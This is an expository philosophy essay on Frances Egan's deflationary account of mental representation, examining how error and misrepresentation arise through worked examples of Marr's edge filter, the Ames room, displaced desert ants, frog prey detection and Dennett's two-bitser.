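# Misrepresentation and error when cognitive content is only an explanatory gloss

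## What a computing system represents, and why it must be able to be wrong

In the philosophy of mind, misrepresentation happens when a mental or neural state occurs but the condition it supposedly represents does not hold. Suppose someone walking at dusk mistakes the border of a shadow for a step and lifts her foot. Her visual system is in a state that normally occurs when the edge of a solid object is in view, but there is no such edge. We would naturally say that her visual system represented an edge where there was only a shadow.

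Computational theories of the mind treat abilities such as seeing and reaching as computations that a brain carries out on its internal states. Scientists who build these theories commonly say that the states represent edges, objects or positions, but philosophers disagree about whether saying so explains anything. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers University, thinks that, strictly speaking, it does not. She holds that the explanation needs only the mathematical function the system computes and some facts about its surroundings. If she is right, it is unclear what it would mean for such a system to be wrong about the world. The same question arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose plausible but false statements are called hallucinations.

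In her 2026 *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan summarizes the position of her 2025 book in three claims. Calling a state a representation does not presuppose a "special, substantive relation" between the state and what it is about. Content is "not an essential property" of the state, since the same kind of state might have had different content or none. And the attribution of content is "always pragmatically motivated", meaning that people attribute content because doing so serves some purpose. She calls the account deflationary. It accepts that the internal states are real but gives less standing to the content attributed to them.

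### An adding machine and its two mappings

A representation has a vehicle, the physical state or structure that has causal effects, and a content, which is how the vehicle represents things as being. The content determines when the representation is accurate. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020), distinguishes vehicle and content using the example of a machine that adds.

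Physically, the machine is a thing in which some states cause others: put it into states p1 and p2, and it goes into p3. Two mappings turn this into addition. The lower one, the realization function (fR), groups physical states into the types that matter to how the machine works, s1, s2 and s3. In an electronic adder, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts might belong to one type, because the rest of the circuit responds to both alike. These types are the vehicles. The upper mapping, the interpretation function (fI), assigns each vehicle a number. The machine computes addition if, whenever s1 and s2 together cause s3,

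fI(s3) = fI(s1) + fI(s2).

If s1 maps to 2 and s2 to 3, the state they cause must be the one that maps to 5.

Nothing inside the machine responds to the numbers, and it would run the same way if nobody had written down the upper mapping. The vehicles, however, are as real as anything in a well-confirmed science. Egan compares them with genes, which molecular biologists group by their power to produce proteins while ignoring much of the underlying chemistry. More than one upper mapping fits the same machine. If we read each vehicle as 2 raised to its old number, the machine multiplies instead of adding, so 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 4 × 8 = 32.

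In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, a reply to the 2025 book, Mace and Roskies doubt that the two halves of the account fit together, calling realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". Their worry has some force, because on Egan's own definition a state counts as a vehicle of representation only once an interpretation assigns it a content. She can claim only that the state and its causal role are real independently of any interpreter.

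### A filter in early vision

The numbers in the adder are mathematical content, meaning the arguments and values of the function to which a system's inputs and outputs are mapped. Egan's standard example from the study of the brain is a filter that the vision scientist David Marr placed at the start of human vision. Marr and Ellen Hildreth (1980), in *Theory of Edge Detection*, began with the problem of finding where light intensity changes sharply in an image. Natural images contain changes at many scales, from the grain of a surface to the outline of a building. Their filter therefore blurs the image first, replacing each intensity with an average in which nearby points count for more than distant ones. The weights follow a Gaussian, or bell curve, which offers the best compromise between keeping the average local and keeping the filter to a narrow range of scales.

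The second step applies the Laplacian, written ∇², which measures how the slope of the intensity is itself changing. It responds in the same way whatever the orientation of a boundary, so one filter can replace a whole set of filters for different directions. The two steps combine into a single pattern of weights:

∇²G(r) = −(1/πσ⁴) · (1 − r²/2σ²) · exp(−r²/2σ²)

Here r is the distance from the centre of the pattern and σ sets the width of the blur. To get the output at a point, the system centres the pattern there, multiplies each surrounding intensity by its weight and adds up the products. The weights are negative near the centre and positive in a ring around it, and they sum to zero, so an evenly lit patch gives zero. At a boundary, the output is positive on the dark side and negative on the bright side. Marr and Hildreth look for the zero-crossing, the point in between where the output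 changes sign.

A single row of brightness values shows the principle. Suppose that after blurring the row reads 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30. For each value that has a neighbour on both sides, add the two neighbours and subtract twice the value itself. The results are 2, 6, 0, −6, −2. The sign changes at the value 20, in the middle of the steepest climb. (Egan describes the filter's output as the rate at which intensity changes. Strictly it is the rate at which that rate changes, though nothing in her argument turns on the difference.)

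This description does not refer to tables, steps or shadows. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan points out that the same device would compute the same function if it were part of an auditory system. She makes the point again with Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, in which the brain finds the movement it needs by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. A mariner who knows the way from his home port to both his ship and a buried treasure can use the same subtraction to find his course from the ship to the treasure.

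The hand and the ship differ in cognitive content, which is what theorists say a state represents in the world. In a theory of vision, the filter's inputs represent light intensities, and structures built from its outputs represent edges. On Egan's account, a computational mechanism has its mathematical content essentially, because the function it computes determines what kind of mechanism it is. It has cognitive content only relative to a setting and a purpose.

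In a review titled *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Nico Orlandi (2026) asks whether mathematical content should be called content. Orlandi reports that Egan's book compares it to measurement. An object with a mass of seven grams bears no meaningful relation to the number seven, which only marks the object's place on a scale. If so, the filter does not represent numbers in any rich sense either. The objection seems fair as a point about the word "content". It also makes error harder to explain, because if mathematical content is only a place on a scale, a state could be wrong about the world only through its cognitive content.

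### The theory and the gloss

Egan divides a computational account of an ability into two parts. One part, the theory proper, does the explaining by specifying the function, the algorithms that compute it, the structures those algorithms operate on and, ultimately, the neural tissue that realizes them. All of this would be true of the mechanism in any environment. But the explanatory target is an ability to do something in a particular kind of world. For vision, it is the ability to see "what is where", in Marr's phrase. The theory proper therefore also has an ecological component, which consists of facts about the normal environment that explain why computing the function is enough for success there.

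One such fact supports the filter. Sharp changes of intensity that appear in the same place at several scales are likely to have a physical cause, such as the boundary of an object or a change in surface reflectance or lighting. But *Zero Crossing Detector*, a short University of Edinburgh guide to the technique, notes that zero-crossings often occur at edges but also in places that are hard to associate with any edge.

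Cognitive content belongs to the second part, the gloss. Egan uses "gloss" to mean an informal characterization, and this one connects the mathematics to the ability it explains. For example, Marr calls one of the structures in his theory an EDGE. Egan uses the capitalized word for the vehicle and treats the claim that it represents an edge as part of the gloss. Such claims help theorists and students follow what happens inside a system. Early in research, they can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has yet worked out. Theorists also use them to classify runs of a causal process as accurate or mistaken. Egan explicitly says that states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss.

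The purpose of the explanation also helps determine the content. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, most of which are flies, and the state that causes the snap correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. A theorist studying the frog's place in its habitat will probably say that the state represents a fly. A theorist studying how the frog's visual system works may prefer to say that it represents a small dark moving thing. These correlations are facts about frogs and their surroundings, but the theorist's question determines which one supplies the content.

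One reader of the precis objected that the same interests determine which correlations enter the ecological component, so theory and gloss cannot be kept separate. Egan replied that theorists describe their target in terms of content from the start, for instance as knowing where an object is, but that their eventual explanation need not use those terms. This answers the charge that the theory presupposes what it should explain. It is a weaker answer to the objection about selection, because theorists still decide which correlations matter, although whether those correlations hold does not depend on their choice.

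### Smoke, tree rings and the power to misrepresent

Philosophers have long held that a state that represents something must be able to represent it falsely. This requirement goes back to Paul Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning. Smoke in a forest naturally means fire, and twelve rings in a stump naturally mean that the tree lived twelve years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that natural meaning does not generate falsity, because if the smoke means fire, there is a fire. A patient's spots mean measles in the same way. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" has non-natural meaning, and it keeps that meaning even when Colleen is well. A tree may fail to add a ring in a very bad season, and someone who counts the rings will then get its age wrong, but the person counting makes that mistake.

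Fred Dretske used the contrast to set a requirement for theories of mind. In the essay "Misrepresentation" (1986), he argued that natural meaning cannot be the whole of mental representation, because minds make mistakes. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), in a passage that Egan quotes, he wrote that "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong" helps to define the notion of interest. He reasoned that getting things right amounts to something like meaning only in a system that could have got them wrong. The stump's twelve rings don't meet this condition, because no number of rings would have been an error. Stephen Stich, discussing the 1988 book, lists a plausible account of misrepresentation first among the requirements that Dretske's own theory must meet.

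The requirement that a representation can be wrong is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a state of someone's brain means whatever causes it. Dogs cause the state, so it seems to mean *dog*. One evening a fox in poor light causes it too, and she seems to have mistaken the fox for a dog. But foxes in poor light are now among the state's causes, so under this theory it means *dog or fox in poor light*, and on this occasion it is true. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, because anything that causes the state becomes part of what it means, so the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted content, and the Stanford Encyclopedia traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor.

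Fodor also had a reply to the obvious repair, which is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. He argued that even if the state means *dog* in good light, something must still explain why it means *dog* at dusk rather than something else. Without that explanation, the state that the fox causes at dusk still doesn't count as a mistake.

Dretske appealed to functions. Edward Feser (2010) explains the idea with Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell that rings although nobody has pushed the button. The ringing does not naturally mean that someone has pushed it, but people treat it as a false signal because the doorbell's function is to indicate when someone pushes the button. That function comes from the people who use doorbells. Dretske hoped that nature also supplies functions, and teleological theories of content have developed this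 idea in several ways.

For Egan, the disjunction problem is fundamentally a problem of determinacy. A state can misrepresent only if it has one definite accuracy condition, because otherwise there is nothing for an occurrence of the state to violate. She doubts that natural relations alone will ever determine a single condition, so she uses explanatory interests to settle what those relations leave open. Once the content is fixed as *fly*, a frog that enters the state when no fly is present misrepresents something else as a fly.

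### A correct computation and a mistaken perception

That gives a sense in which the frog can be wrong, but it raises a problem in the case of the walker at dusk. Light intensity changes sharply along the border of the shadow. The filter in her visual system takes in those intensities and outputs the values that the formula assigns to them, with a zero-crossing where there should be one. Marr and Hildreth list shadows among the causes of intensity changes in an image, so by their theory a zero-crossing at the border of a shadow is correct. The mathematical content is right at every step. The ecological component is also correct, since one exception on a dark pavement doesn't change the facts about what normally causes intensity changes.

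A falsehood appears only when someone adds the gloss that the structure in the walker's visual system represents the edge of a solid thing. A different gloss would remove the falsehood. Egan's 2014 paper describes Marr's EDGE as representing a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. A shadow's border is a change in illumination, so on that reading the structure was accurate. Disjunctive contents like this one made trouble for causal theories, but here the theorist is free to choose one. If the essential content is correct and a theorist chose the false content for convenience, the walker's error begins to look like a product of how someone described her, even though she lifted her foot for a step that was not there.

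A realist about content can avoid this result by denying that cognitive content is a gloss. Orlandi argues that even if we can't specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on anyone's interests. The plausible candidates depend on how the mechanism works, the system it belongs to and its environment. This view preserves the possibility of error, but the realist must then explain which natural facts fix the content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is no agreed way to separate the causes that determine content from the rest without presupposing meaning.

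Noam Chomsky, as Egan reports his view, holds that notions such as misperception and error reflect parochial human interests and have no significant place in a science of the mind. Egan agrees that these notions lie outside the theory proper, but replies that theorists cannot do without them, because the abilities they set out to explain can be exercised well or badly. She proposes that an error occurs when the computation is carried out as usual but, under current conditions, fails to serve the ability in question.

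## How the same computation can succeed in one setting and fail in another

Egan's 2014 paper presents this account of error as the fifth of seven properties of cognitive content. Someone explaining vision assumes that people can generally see what is where, and asks how they do it. That ability is the standard by which any particular run of the visual system succeeds or fails. The filter computes its usual function, which is enough for seeing in most surroundings but not, for instance, in poor light. Egan introduces misrepresentation only after this, as "something we attribute to the device" when its usual mathematical work fails to accomplish the task.

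Success, on this account, is a relation between a function f, an environment E and a task T. The environment determines which inputs a situation produces and what happens when the body acts on the outputs. The task determines which results count as doing the job. Let S(f, E, T) mean that computing f in E is enough for T. A mismatch is then a case in which the system computes f and

S(f, E-normal, T) is true, but S(f, E-now, T) is false.

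Egan does not use this notation, but her paragraph contains all its parts.

A change in any of the three can turn success into failure, even when only the task changes. Orlandi mentions the aneroid barometer, which responds to air pressure and can also serve as an altimeter. Suppose a storm lowers the pressure by 10 hectopascals while the instrument sits on a shelf near sea level. It still works correctly as a weather instrument, but its altitude reading is now about 80 metres too high. The mechanism and the weather are the same under both descriptions, so we could not tell from the instrument's workings alone whether it had gone wrong.

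### The same numbers from a boundary and a shadow

Suppose that six neighbouring points in an image have the intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50. The same sum as in the earlier row of brightness values gives 0, 40, −40, 0 at the four inner points. The sign changes between the third point and the fourth, which is where the intensity jumps. (This leaves out Marr's smoothing, which would spread the jump over more points but leave the sign change in the same place.)

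The jump might come from the boundary of a dark box in front of a pale wall or from the border of a shadow on a pavement. If the six numbers are the same, the output is the same. Many real shadows have soft borders, and colour, movement and a second eye usually help people tell a shadow from an object, so this example assumes those cues are missing. If the task then requires one response to the box and another to the shadow, a better filter would not help, because no function of these six numbers can give the right response both times. A visual system can at best give the response that is right more often. If 95 out of 100 such jumps came from solid boundaries, a system that responded to them all as solid boundaries would be right 95 times and wrong five times, using the same computation each time.

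In *Representationalism Defended*, a set of comments on Egan's paper, Matthen describes an image that looks like a photograph of a sphere but could be a clever lighting effect. The visual system does not distinguish the two, so the same analysis of how it produces its representation of a sphere applies to both. Matthen calls this the Problem of Error and concludes that an analysis of the mechanism cannot, by itself, explain what it is to represent a sphere. Egan could agree, since her account of error also needs an environment and a task. They disagree about what else is needed. Matthen looks to people's responses, such as cupping their hands to pick the object up, and thinks content helps to explain them.

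Egan imagines a mechanism called Visua, which computes depth from the disparity of points in the retinal image, and a physical duplicate of it on a planet where light behaves differently. There, the duplicate's states vary with shadows rather than with the boundaries of objects, and tracking shadows helps the creatures on that planet see what is where. The two mechanisms compute the same functions in the same way, but a state set off by a shadow is an error on Earth and a success on the other planet.

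The walker at dusk fits this pattern less neatly than the imaginary planet does, because shadows are common on Earth and a pavement in the evening is hardly a foreign environment. Egan puts "abnormal" in quotation marks, and her examples range from a moment of bad light to a specially built room. To cover them all, E-now has to include the circumstances of a single occasion, while E-normal consists of general facts about what usually causes what. The account therefore needs a criterion for which circumstances are normal. Frequency is an obvious candidate, but Egan does not commit to it in her discussion of error.

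### The Ames room

The specially built room is an Ames room. Its back wall slants, so one far corner is much farther from the viewer than the other, but the room looks rectangular from one peephole. Two people of the same height standing in those corners seem to differ enormously in size. Egan describes the light in such a room as systematically distorted. The light actually travels normally and the room's shape is unusual, but her argument depends only on the absence of the usual link between the image and the room's layout.

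A simplified calculation shows where the failure comes from. Suppose that the visual system estimates a person's height by taking the ratio of height to distance, which it can get from the image, and multiplying it by the distance that a rectangular room would imply. Two people, each 1.8 m tall, stand 3 m and 6 m away. Their ratios are 0.6 and 0.3. If the room were rectangular, both corners would be 3 m away, so the estimates are

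0.6 × 3 = 1.8 m and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 m.

The multiplication is correct both times, and in an ordinary room it would also give the correct heights. Here it gives half the second person's actual height, because the two corners are not equally far away.

The shadow at dusk misleads the walker once, but in the Ames room the same computation fails every time someone looks through the peephole. Egan argues that if a room like this were someone's normal environment, so that the structures in her visual system did not help her to see, theorists might assign those structures no cognitive content at all, and they would then have nothing to misrepresent. A person who misjudged every wall for her whole life would therefore make fewer perceptual errors than a tourist who spends five minutes in the room. That sounds odd, but the oddity is only in the gloss. Computing f in the Ames room is not enough for either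 person to see what is where. The tourist differs only in having a normal environment where computing f is enough, which Egan takes to be necessary for misrepresentation.

### Moving a desert ant

When navigation fails, an observer can measure the error in metres. The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages alone on the flat salt pans of Tunisia and heads home by path integration, which Egan lists alongside Marr's filter as an example of a function that a computational theory specifies. The ant keeps a running total of the distances and directions it has walked. This total gives it a home vector, the direction and distance back to the nest. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the ants get direction from light in the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from their strides and the visual motion their running produces.

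Put the nest at (0, 0), with the first number for metres east and the second for metres north. An ant walks 30 m east and 40 m north and finds food at (30, 40). Its home vector is (−30, −40), which is 50 m long. If nobody interferes, it runs

(30, 40) + (−30, −40) = (0, 0)

and is home. Now suppose that an experimenter picks it up at the food and puts it down 25 m farther east, at (55, 40). The ant has taken no steps, so its home vector stays the same:

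(55, 40) + (−30, −40) = (25, 0).

The ant ends up 25 m east of the nest after running the correct vector for the journey it made. In general, if the ant walks from the nest to a point p and someone then moves it by d, it finishes at p + d − p = d. It misses the nest by exactly the distance it was moved, however long or winding its trip was. If no one moves it, d is zero and it reaches the nest.

Biologists have been moving ants in this way for decades. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* describes the basic test, in which researchers trained ants to visit a feeder 10 m from the nest, caught them there and released them about 100 m away. The ants immediately ran their 10 m home vector, although it ended nowhere near the nest. Voegeli and colleagues recount a stranger result from earlier work by Knaden and Wehner, who carried ants from the food directly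 to the nest entrance, amid the smell of the nest and nestmates running in and out. Instead of going in, the ants hurried away in the direction that would have led from the feeder to the nest.

Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, compared ants at the same nest that had different amounts of their home vector left to run. They flattened the mound around the nest to remove visual cues and put a feeder 12 m away. They caught ants at the feeder, moved them to another part of the salt pan, and let each one run 2 m of its home vector. They then released each ant, with 10 m still to run, half a metre downwind of its own nest, in the plume of carbon dioxide from the entrance. Over 90% ignored the plume and ran on in a fairly straight line, away from the nest. Of the ants that had first run off the whole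 12 m, 97% followed the plume immediately, so the first group did not fail because the plume was too weak to detect.

Ignoring the plume normally protects the ant. All nests of this species give off carbon dioxide, and colonies are highly aggressive towards one another. A plume that an ant meets with 10 m still to run will normally come from a foreign nest. In the experiment, the plume came from the ants' own nest, half a metre away, so the same response kept them out of it.

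The experiment also produced the opposite failure. An ant that reaches the end of its vector without finding the nest searches in widening loops and builds up a new vector that points back to where the search began. Among ants whose search vector had reached 10 m, 70% followed the plume into their own nest. When the researchers released other searching ants beside a foreign nest, a third went in, and the residents attacked them at once. Following a plume during a search can therefore save an ant or kill it, depending on whose nest the plume comes from.

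Building up the search vector took about ten minutes in the sun, so heat or delay might have caused the change in behaviour. To check, Spehr and colleagues took ants that had 10 m of their original vector left and made them wait in the sun for 10, 60 or 120 minutes. Some died during the two longer waits, but 80%, 80% and 76% of those tested, respectively, still ignored their nest's plume. The theory proper for this behaviour is still incomplete, because the experiment leaves open whether an ant has two separate vectors or a single vector whose effect depends on whether the ant is heading home or searching.

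Real ants are also less exact than the arithmetic. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, cite evidence that desert ants make systematic directional errors on two-leg trips and underestimate distance more the farther they travel. An ant that nobody has moved can therefore miss its nest too. Whether it has computed vector addition badly or a slightly different function well depends on which function we think it is supposed to compute. The arithmetic also assumes featureless ground. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience of a familiar route* notes that when the home vector and the surrounding view point in different directions, desert ants head somewhere in between. Success also needs a time limit, because lost ants search, and the ant that ends up 25 m from home may still find it later. Spehr and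 colleagues counted an ant as successful if it entered the nest within a minute.

Voegeli and colleagues found an effect in ants that resembles the Ames room illusion. They trained ants to visit two feeders, 4.5 m and 5.7 m from the nest and 4.1 m apart, inside aluminium channels that ran at 45 degrees to each other. Inside a channel an ant sees only a strip of sky about 53 degrees wide, which disturbs its compass by an amount that depends on the time of day and the direction of the channel. From earlier measurements of these compass errors, the researchers calculated where the ants should expect the second feeder to be. The calculated distances between the feeders ranged from 2.3 m to 5.7 m. When the researchers removed the feeders, the ants concentrated their searches closer to the calculated positions than to the real one. This is good evidence for Egan's claim that a failure can come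 from a mechanism doing its usual work, because if the compass had simply broken down in the channels, nobody could have calculated in advance where the ants would search.

### What sorting the runs adds

Egan writes in her 2020 chapter that the theory proper is enough to explain a system's success "(and occasional failure)" at its task. The ant example supports this claim, with one qualification. In the normal environment, nothing moves an ant very far between the food and the nest, and this general fact helps to explain why path integration usually works. To explain one particular failure, we also need to know that someone moved this ant 25 m east. That fact concerns the ant's location, not the meaning of its internal states, so this failure can be explained without content. Some philosophers think that other failures do need content to explain them.

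With the gloss added, we can classify runs as accurate or mistaken. In her precis, Egan counts a run as accurate when a state has its normal cause and as a mistake when it does not. If we say that the home vector represents where the nest is, the undisturbed ant's vector is accurate, and the other ant's vector becomes false when the experimenter puts that ant down. This distinction is not in the equation, where zero and 25 m are just two values of d. Voegeli and colleagues use a gloss of this kind when they call the calculated location of the second feeder its "ant-subjective position". They derived the location itself from the geometry of the channels and the known behaviour of the compass.

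Egan's descriptions of the line between accurate and mistaken runs do not always agree. In the 2014 paper, misrepresentation occurs when the usual computation fails to accomplish the task. But suppose that an ant computes the right vector in the usual way, and a robber fly catches it before it reaches the nest. Taken literally, the 2014 wording makes this a case of misrepresentation, which Egan surely does not intend. Her 2020 wording avoids the problem, because there a state misrepresents only if it occurs when the condition assigned to it does not hold. The 2020 wording can also conflict with that of the precis. Suppose that an ant 50 m from home has underestimated the distance as 45 m, and a gust of wind then blows it 5 m towards the nest. Its vector is now correct and takes it home. By the 2020 wording the vector is accurate, but by the wording of the precis the run looks like a mistake,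 since a vector of 45 m normally results from walking 45 m.

As the robber fly case shows, the sorting separates ants that misrepresented where the nest was from ants that were merely unlucky, which a record of who got home does not do. However, we could draw the same distinction without appealing to content. The ecological component already includes a correlation between the home vector and the position of the nest, and we could call a run mistaken whenever that correlation fails. This requires only positions and distances, but we have to choose that correlation over others. The vector also correlates with the steps the ant has taken, and that correlation still held after the experimenter moved the ant.

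The finished explanation of the ant's behavior therefore loses very little if it leaves out the sorting of runs into successes and failures. A biologist could record each ant's distance from its nest at every stage and predict where it would end up, without ever describing a run as a mistake. But the explanation would be much harder to discover that way. An ant that always gets home might be smelling the nest, recognizing landmarks or adding up its steps, and biologists can't tell which from its successes alone. They learned which method it uses by looking for situations where an ant relying on one of them would go wrong.

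Mace and Roskies make a broader version of this point about neuroscience. Researchers look for a neural signal that correlates with what they take to be its content, such as a feature of a stimulus. They then revise their view of the signal, the content and the function together. They may even change their minds about what the vehicle is, for example by deciding that the timing of the signals matters and not just their rate. Mace and Roskies conclude that content belongs inside the theory. Yet they allow that a complete theory might describe what the tissue is doing in purely causal language. If so, their argument shows that researchers need content to find the theory, which Egan can accept, but not that the theory itself needs content. Shagrir poses a greater threat to Egan's view in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, where he claims that content helps to determine which mathematical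 function a system computes. If he is right, f itself depends on content, and we cannot describe the mismatch first and add the content afterwards.

A theorist loses more by not sorting runs into successes and failures in the case of vision than in the case of the ant. Whether the ant has returned to its nest depends on where its body is, which an observer can measure. But someone who sees a step in front of her is already in a state that can be right or wrong. We could replace seeing with something an observer can measure, such as lifting one's feet only at real steps. The walker at dusk would fail that test, but we would then have a theory of walking rather than of vision. Egan does not claim that we could do without content here. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation*, a 2025 review of her book, reports that she considers content indispensable for keeping mathematical explanations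 relevant to the mind. A theorist who does not sort the runs can still explain what the walker's visual system did and why the same computation serves her well in daylight, but he cannot describe her as having misperceived the pavement.

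## Whether what counts as an error depends on who is explaining

A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it, because the pellet puts the frog's visual system into the state that normally occurs when a fly goes by. On Egan's account, whether the frog has misrepresented anything depends on the content of that state, and that content depends partly on what a theorist wants to explain.

The table compares three objects with three contents that philosophers have proposed. A researcher has filled the inedible fly with wax and dangles it from a thread.

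| Content of the state | Edible fly | Lead pellet | Inedible fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fly* | accurate | error | accurate |
| *frog food* | accurate | error | error |
| *small dark moving thing* | accurate | accurate | accurate |

The frog does the same thing in all nine cells. Egan's list of candidates is longer and includes *fly or BB* (a BB is a small metal shot), *fly stage* (a fly during a short stretch of its life) and *undetached fly part*. The last two come from W. V. Quine's puzzle about translation. They are a problem for anyone who wants a single correct content, but they don't change which snaps count as errors. Whenever a fly is in front of the frog, so are a fly stage and undetached fly parts, so their rows would match the row for *fly*. *Fly or BB* does change a verdict, because it makes a snap at a BB accurate.

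Egan chooses among the contents according to what she wants to emphasize. She matches *fly* to the study of the frog's habitat and *small dark moving thing* to the study of its vision. *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models* (2018) adds that *fly* draws attention to what usually causes the state, and *frog food* to what happens after the frog swallows. According to Orlandi's report of the 2025 book, someone asking how a toad's visual system evolved would choose *nutritious flying object*, while someone asking how it works now would choose *moving wormlike stimulus*.

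These reasons partly reflect different tasks. The frog's snap at the pellet fails if the ability being explained is feeding, but succeeds if it is picking out small moving objects. Once two biologists agree on the task, they cannot turn a failure into a success by choosing a different word. To that extent, the explainer chooses which ability to explain, but the frog's situation determines whether the snap succeeds.

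But agreeing on the task does not always settle the content. Suppose both biologists want to explain how frogs feed, but one assigns the content *fly* and the other *frog food*. They agree that the wax-filled fly leaves the frog hungry but disagree about whether the frog misrepresented it. Egan offers only convenience to settle this, and it is hard to see what else the disagreement could be about.

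### One textbook for two planets

Egan adapts an example from Gabriel Segal to show how convenience can decide which content a theorist assigns. Visua is an imaginary mechanism that computes depth. It has a physical duplicate on Twin Earth, where the same states vary with shadows. A theorist on Earth has written a popular textbook that describes Visua as representing edges, and an editor at MIT Press asks for a new edition that will sell on both planets. The mathematics, the algorithms and the account of the neural hardware can stay the same, but neither *edge* nor *shadow* works as the content on both planets. The theorist therefore invents a more general property, the edgedow, which covers edges and shadows.

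The new edition sells badly on Earth. Readers wanted to know how people see what is where, and they now have to consult a cumbersome appendix explaining how edgedows relate to the edges around them. The editor drops her plan for a further, intergalactic edition and commissions a separate interpretation for each planet. Egan's point is that *edgedow* is scientifically as respectable a content as *edge*. It is still a property out in the world, and a third planet where light behaved differently again might need yet another word. *Edge* is the better choice on Earth because it helps answer the questions people there ask.

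Egan does not say how the interplanetary edition would treat mistakes, but we can infer it. Suppose that on Earth a state of this kind occurs in response to a shadow. Under the first edition, the state misrepresents the shadow as an edge, but under the new one it accurately represents an edgedow, because a shadow is an edgedow. The person still fails to see what is where, and the theorist would have to record that failure in the appendix for Earth, as a case where an edgedow was not an edge.

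In her 2025 book, Egan compares a change of content to a change of measuring scale. She considers two physically identical people, one living among water and the other among a liquid that only resembles it. We can pick out the same inner state in both by different contents, she writes, much as 212 on the Fahrenheit scale and 100 on the Celsius scale pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* objects that the two numbers refer to one property, while the two contents refer to different substances. The objection matters even more for error, because switching from *edge* to *shadow* can turn an accurate state into a mistaken one, while switching a thermometer from Fahrenheit to Celsius never makes a correct reading incorrect. Egan could fairly reply that she meant the comparison to cover only how we identify the inner state, but the comparison would then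 show nothing about accuracy.

### A coin machine goes to Panama

Dennett (1988) makes a related point in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* with a device he calls a two-bitser, which accepts quarters in an American drinks machine. When someone inserts a quarter, the device normally goes into a state that he labels Q. Sometimes it also goes into Q for a slug, a worthless disc of about the right size and weight, and sometimes it rejects a good quarter. We call both outcomes mistakes because the people who built, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters. If we considered only its physics, we could call it a detector of quarters-or-slugs.

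Panama has a coin called the quarter-balboa. Dennett reports, citing a coin dealer, that American mints struck those dated 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as quarters, and that standard vending machines cannot tell the two apart. If someone ships the two-bitser to Panama and installs it there, nothing inside it changes. The same objects still put it into the same physical state, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and an American quarter is a slug.

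Dennett then asks whether the device correctly detects the first balboa put into it. He thinks it does if the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the device because it can detect balboas, even if its counter still shows the coins it took in the United States. If the device arrived in Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing until somebody puts the device to use. The relevant purposes are the owner's. A visiting engineer's description of the device does not change which coins it should accept. Dennett's example therefore gives more support to the claim that error depends on purposes than to the claim that it depends on who is explaining.

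Dennett's opponents accept all this for machines, but they think that a person's thought has a definite meaning however anyone interprets it. Dennett replies by imagining a robot that someone builds to guard her body while she sleeps until 2401. The robot finds its own fuel, makes plans and forms alliances, but on his opponents' view, its states have only the meaning they inherit from her purposes. Dennett argues that by the same reasoning, our own states inherit their meaning from natural selection, since living bodies evolved as machines for preserving genes. Natural selection has no thoughts we could consult, so he concludes that if two accounts of what an organ is for have equally good support, there is no further fact about which one is right.

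For the frog, the choice of content can also determine where the error is. If the signal from the eye means that a fly is approaching, a pellet makes the signal false. Dennett observes that if the signal means only that a dark patch is moving across the retina, it is true and the error is at some later stage in the brain. An interpreter who keeps adding causes to the content, as in the disjunction problem, can remove the error from every stage.

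Egan differs from Dennett in two ways. She says that her view is not interpretivism as philosophers usually understand it, because the vehicles have their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. She also gives evolution no special authority over content. Knowing what a structure did for the frog's ancestors may not help much in explaining how the frog's visual system works today.

### Errors that need no interpreter

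Teleological theories hold that evolution determines what counts as an error. On these theories, a state represents whatever condition it has the biological function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it occurs without that condition. A frog can therefore make a mistake even if no one is explaining its behavior.

Ruth Millikan, who developed the first such theory in 1984, looks at the mechanisms that use the state. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors to survive only when they caught food. On her view the state therefore represents frog food, and the frog misrepresents both the pellet and the wax-filled fly. Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the state. That mechanism responds to an object's size, darkness and movement, and evolution favoured it for doing so. On her view the state represents something small, dark and moving, so it represents the pellet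 correctly, even though the frog gets nothing to eat. The frog's visual system would misrepresent a large, pale, motionless stone if damage made it produce the same state in response.

So of two theories that make error independent of interpreters, one counts the frog's response to the pellet as an error and the other does not. Egan takes this disagreement as evidence against the whole approach. Teleological theorists have at various times proposed all three contents in the table, and if the function is indeterminate, it cannot supply a determinate content. Disagreement alone does not prove that the function is indeterminate, since geologists can disagree about the age of a rock that has only one age. Still, the frog's evolutionary history seems to support both descriptions. Frogs with this mechanism did well because it responded to small dark moving things, and responding to them was useful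 because they were food. Millikan and Neander agree on that history but disagree about which part of it fixes the content.

The same difficulty arises with fish, which, like many animals, have neural circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. Dennett recounts the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's suggested explanation, which is that almost the only thing in nature that looks symmetrical in this way is another animal facing the viewer. When such a circuit responds, the fish turns and prepares to flee. Suppose it does this in front of a symmetrical aquarium ornament. The circuit's response is accurate if it represents symmetry, but it is a false alarm if it represents that something is looking at the fish, though perhaps an acceptable one if it allows faster detection. Dennett doubts that anything in nature determines exactly which content the response has.

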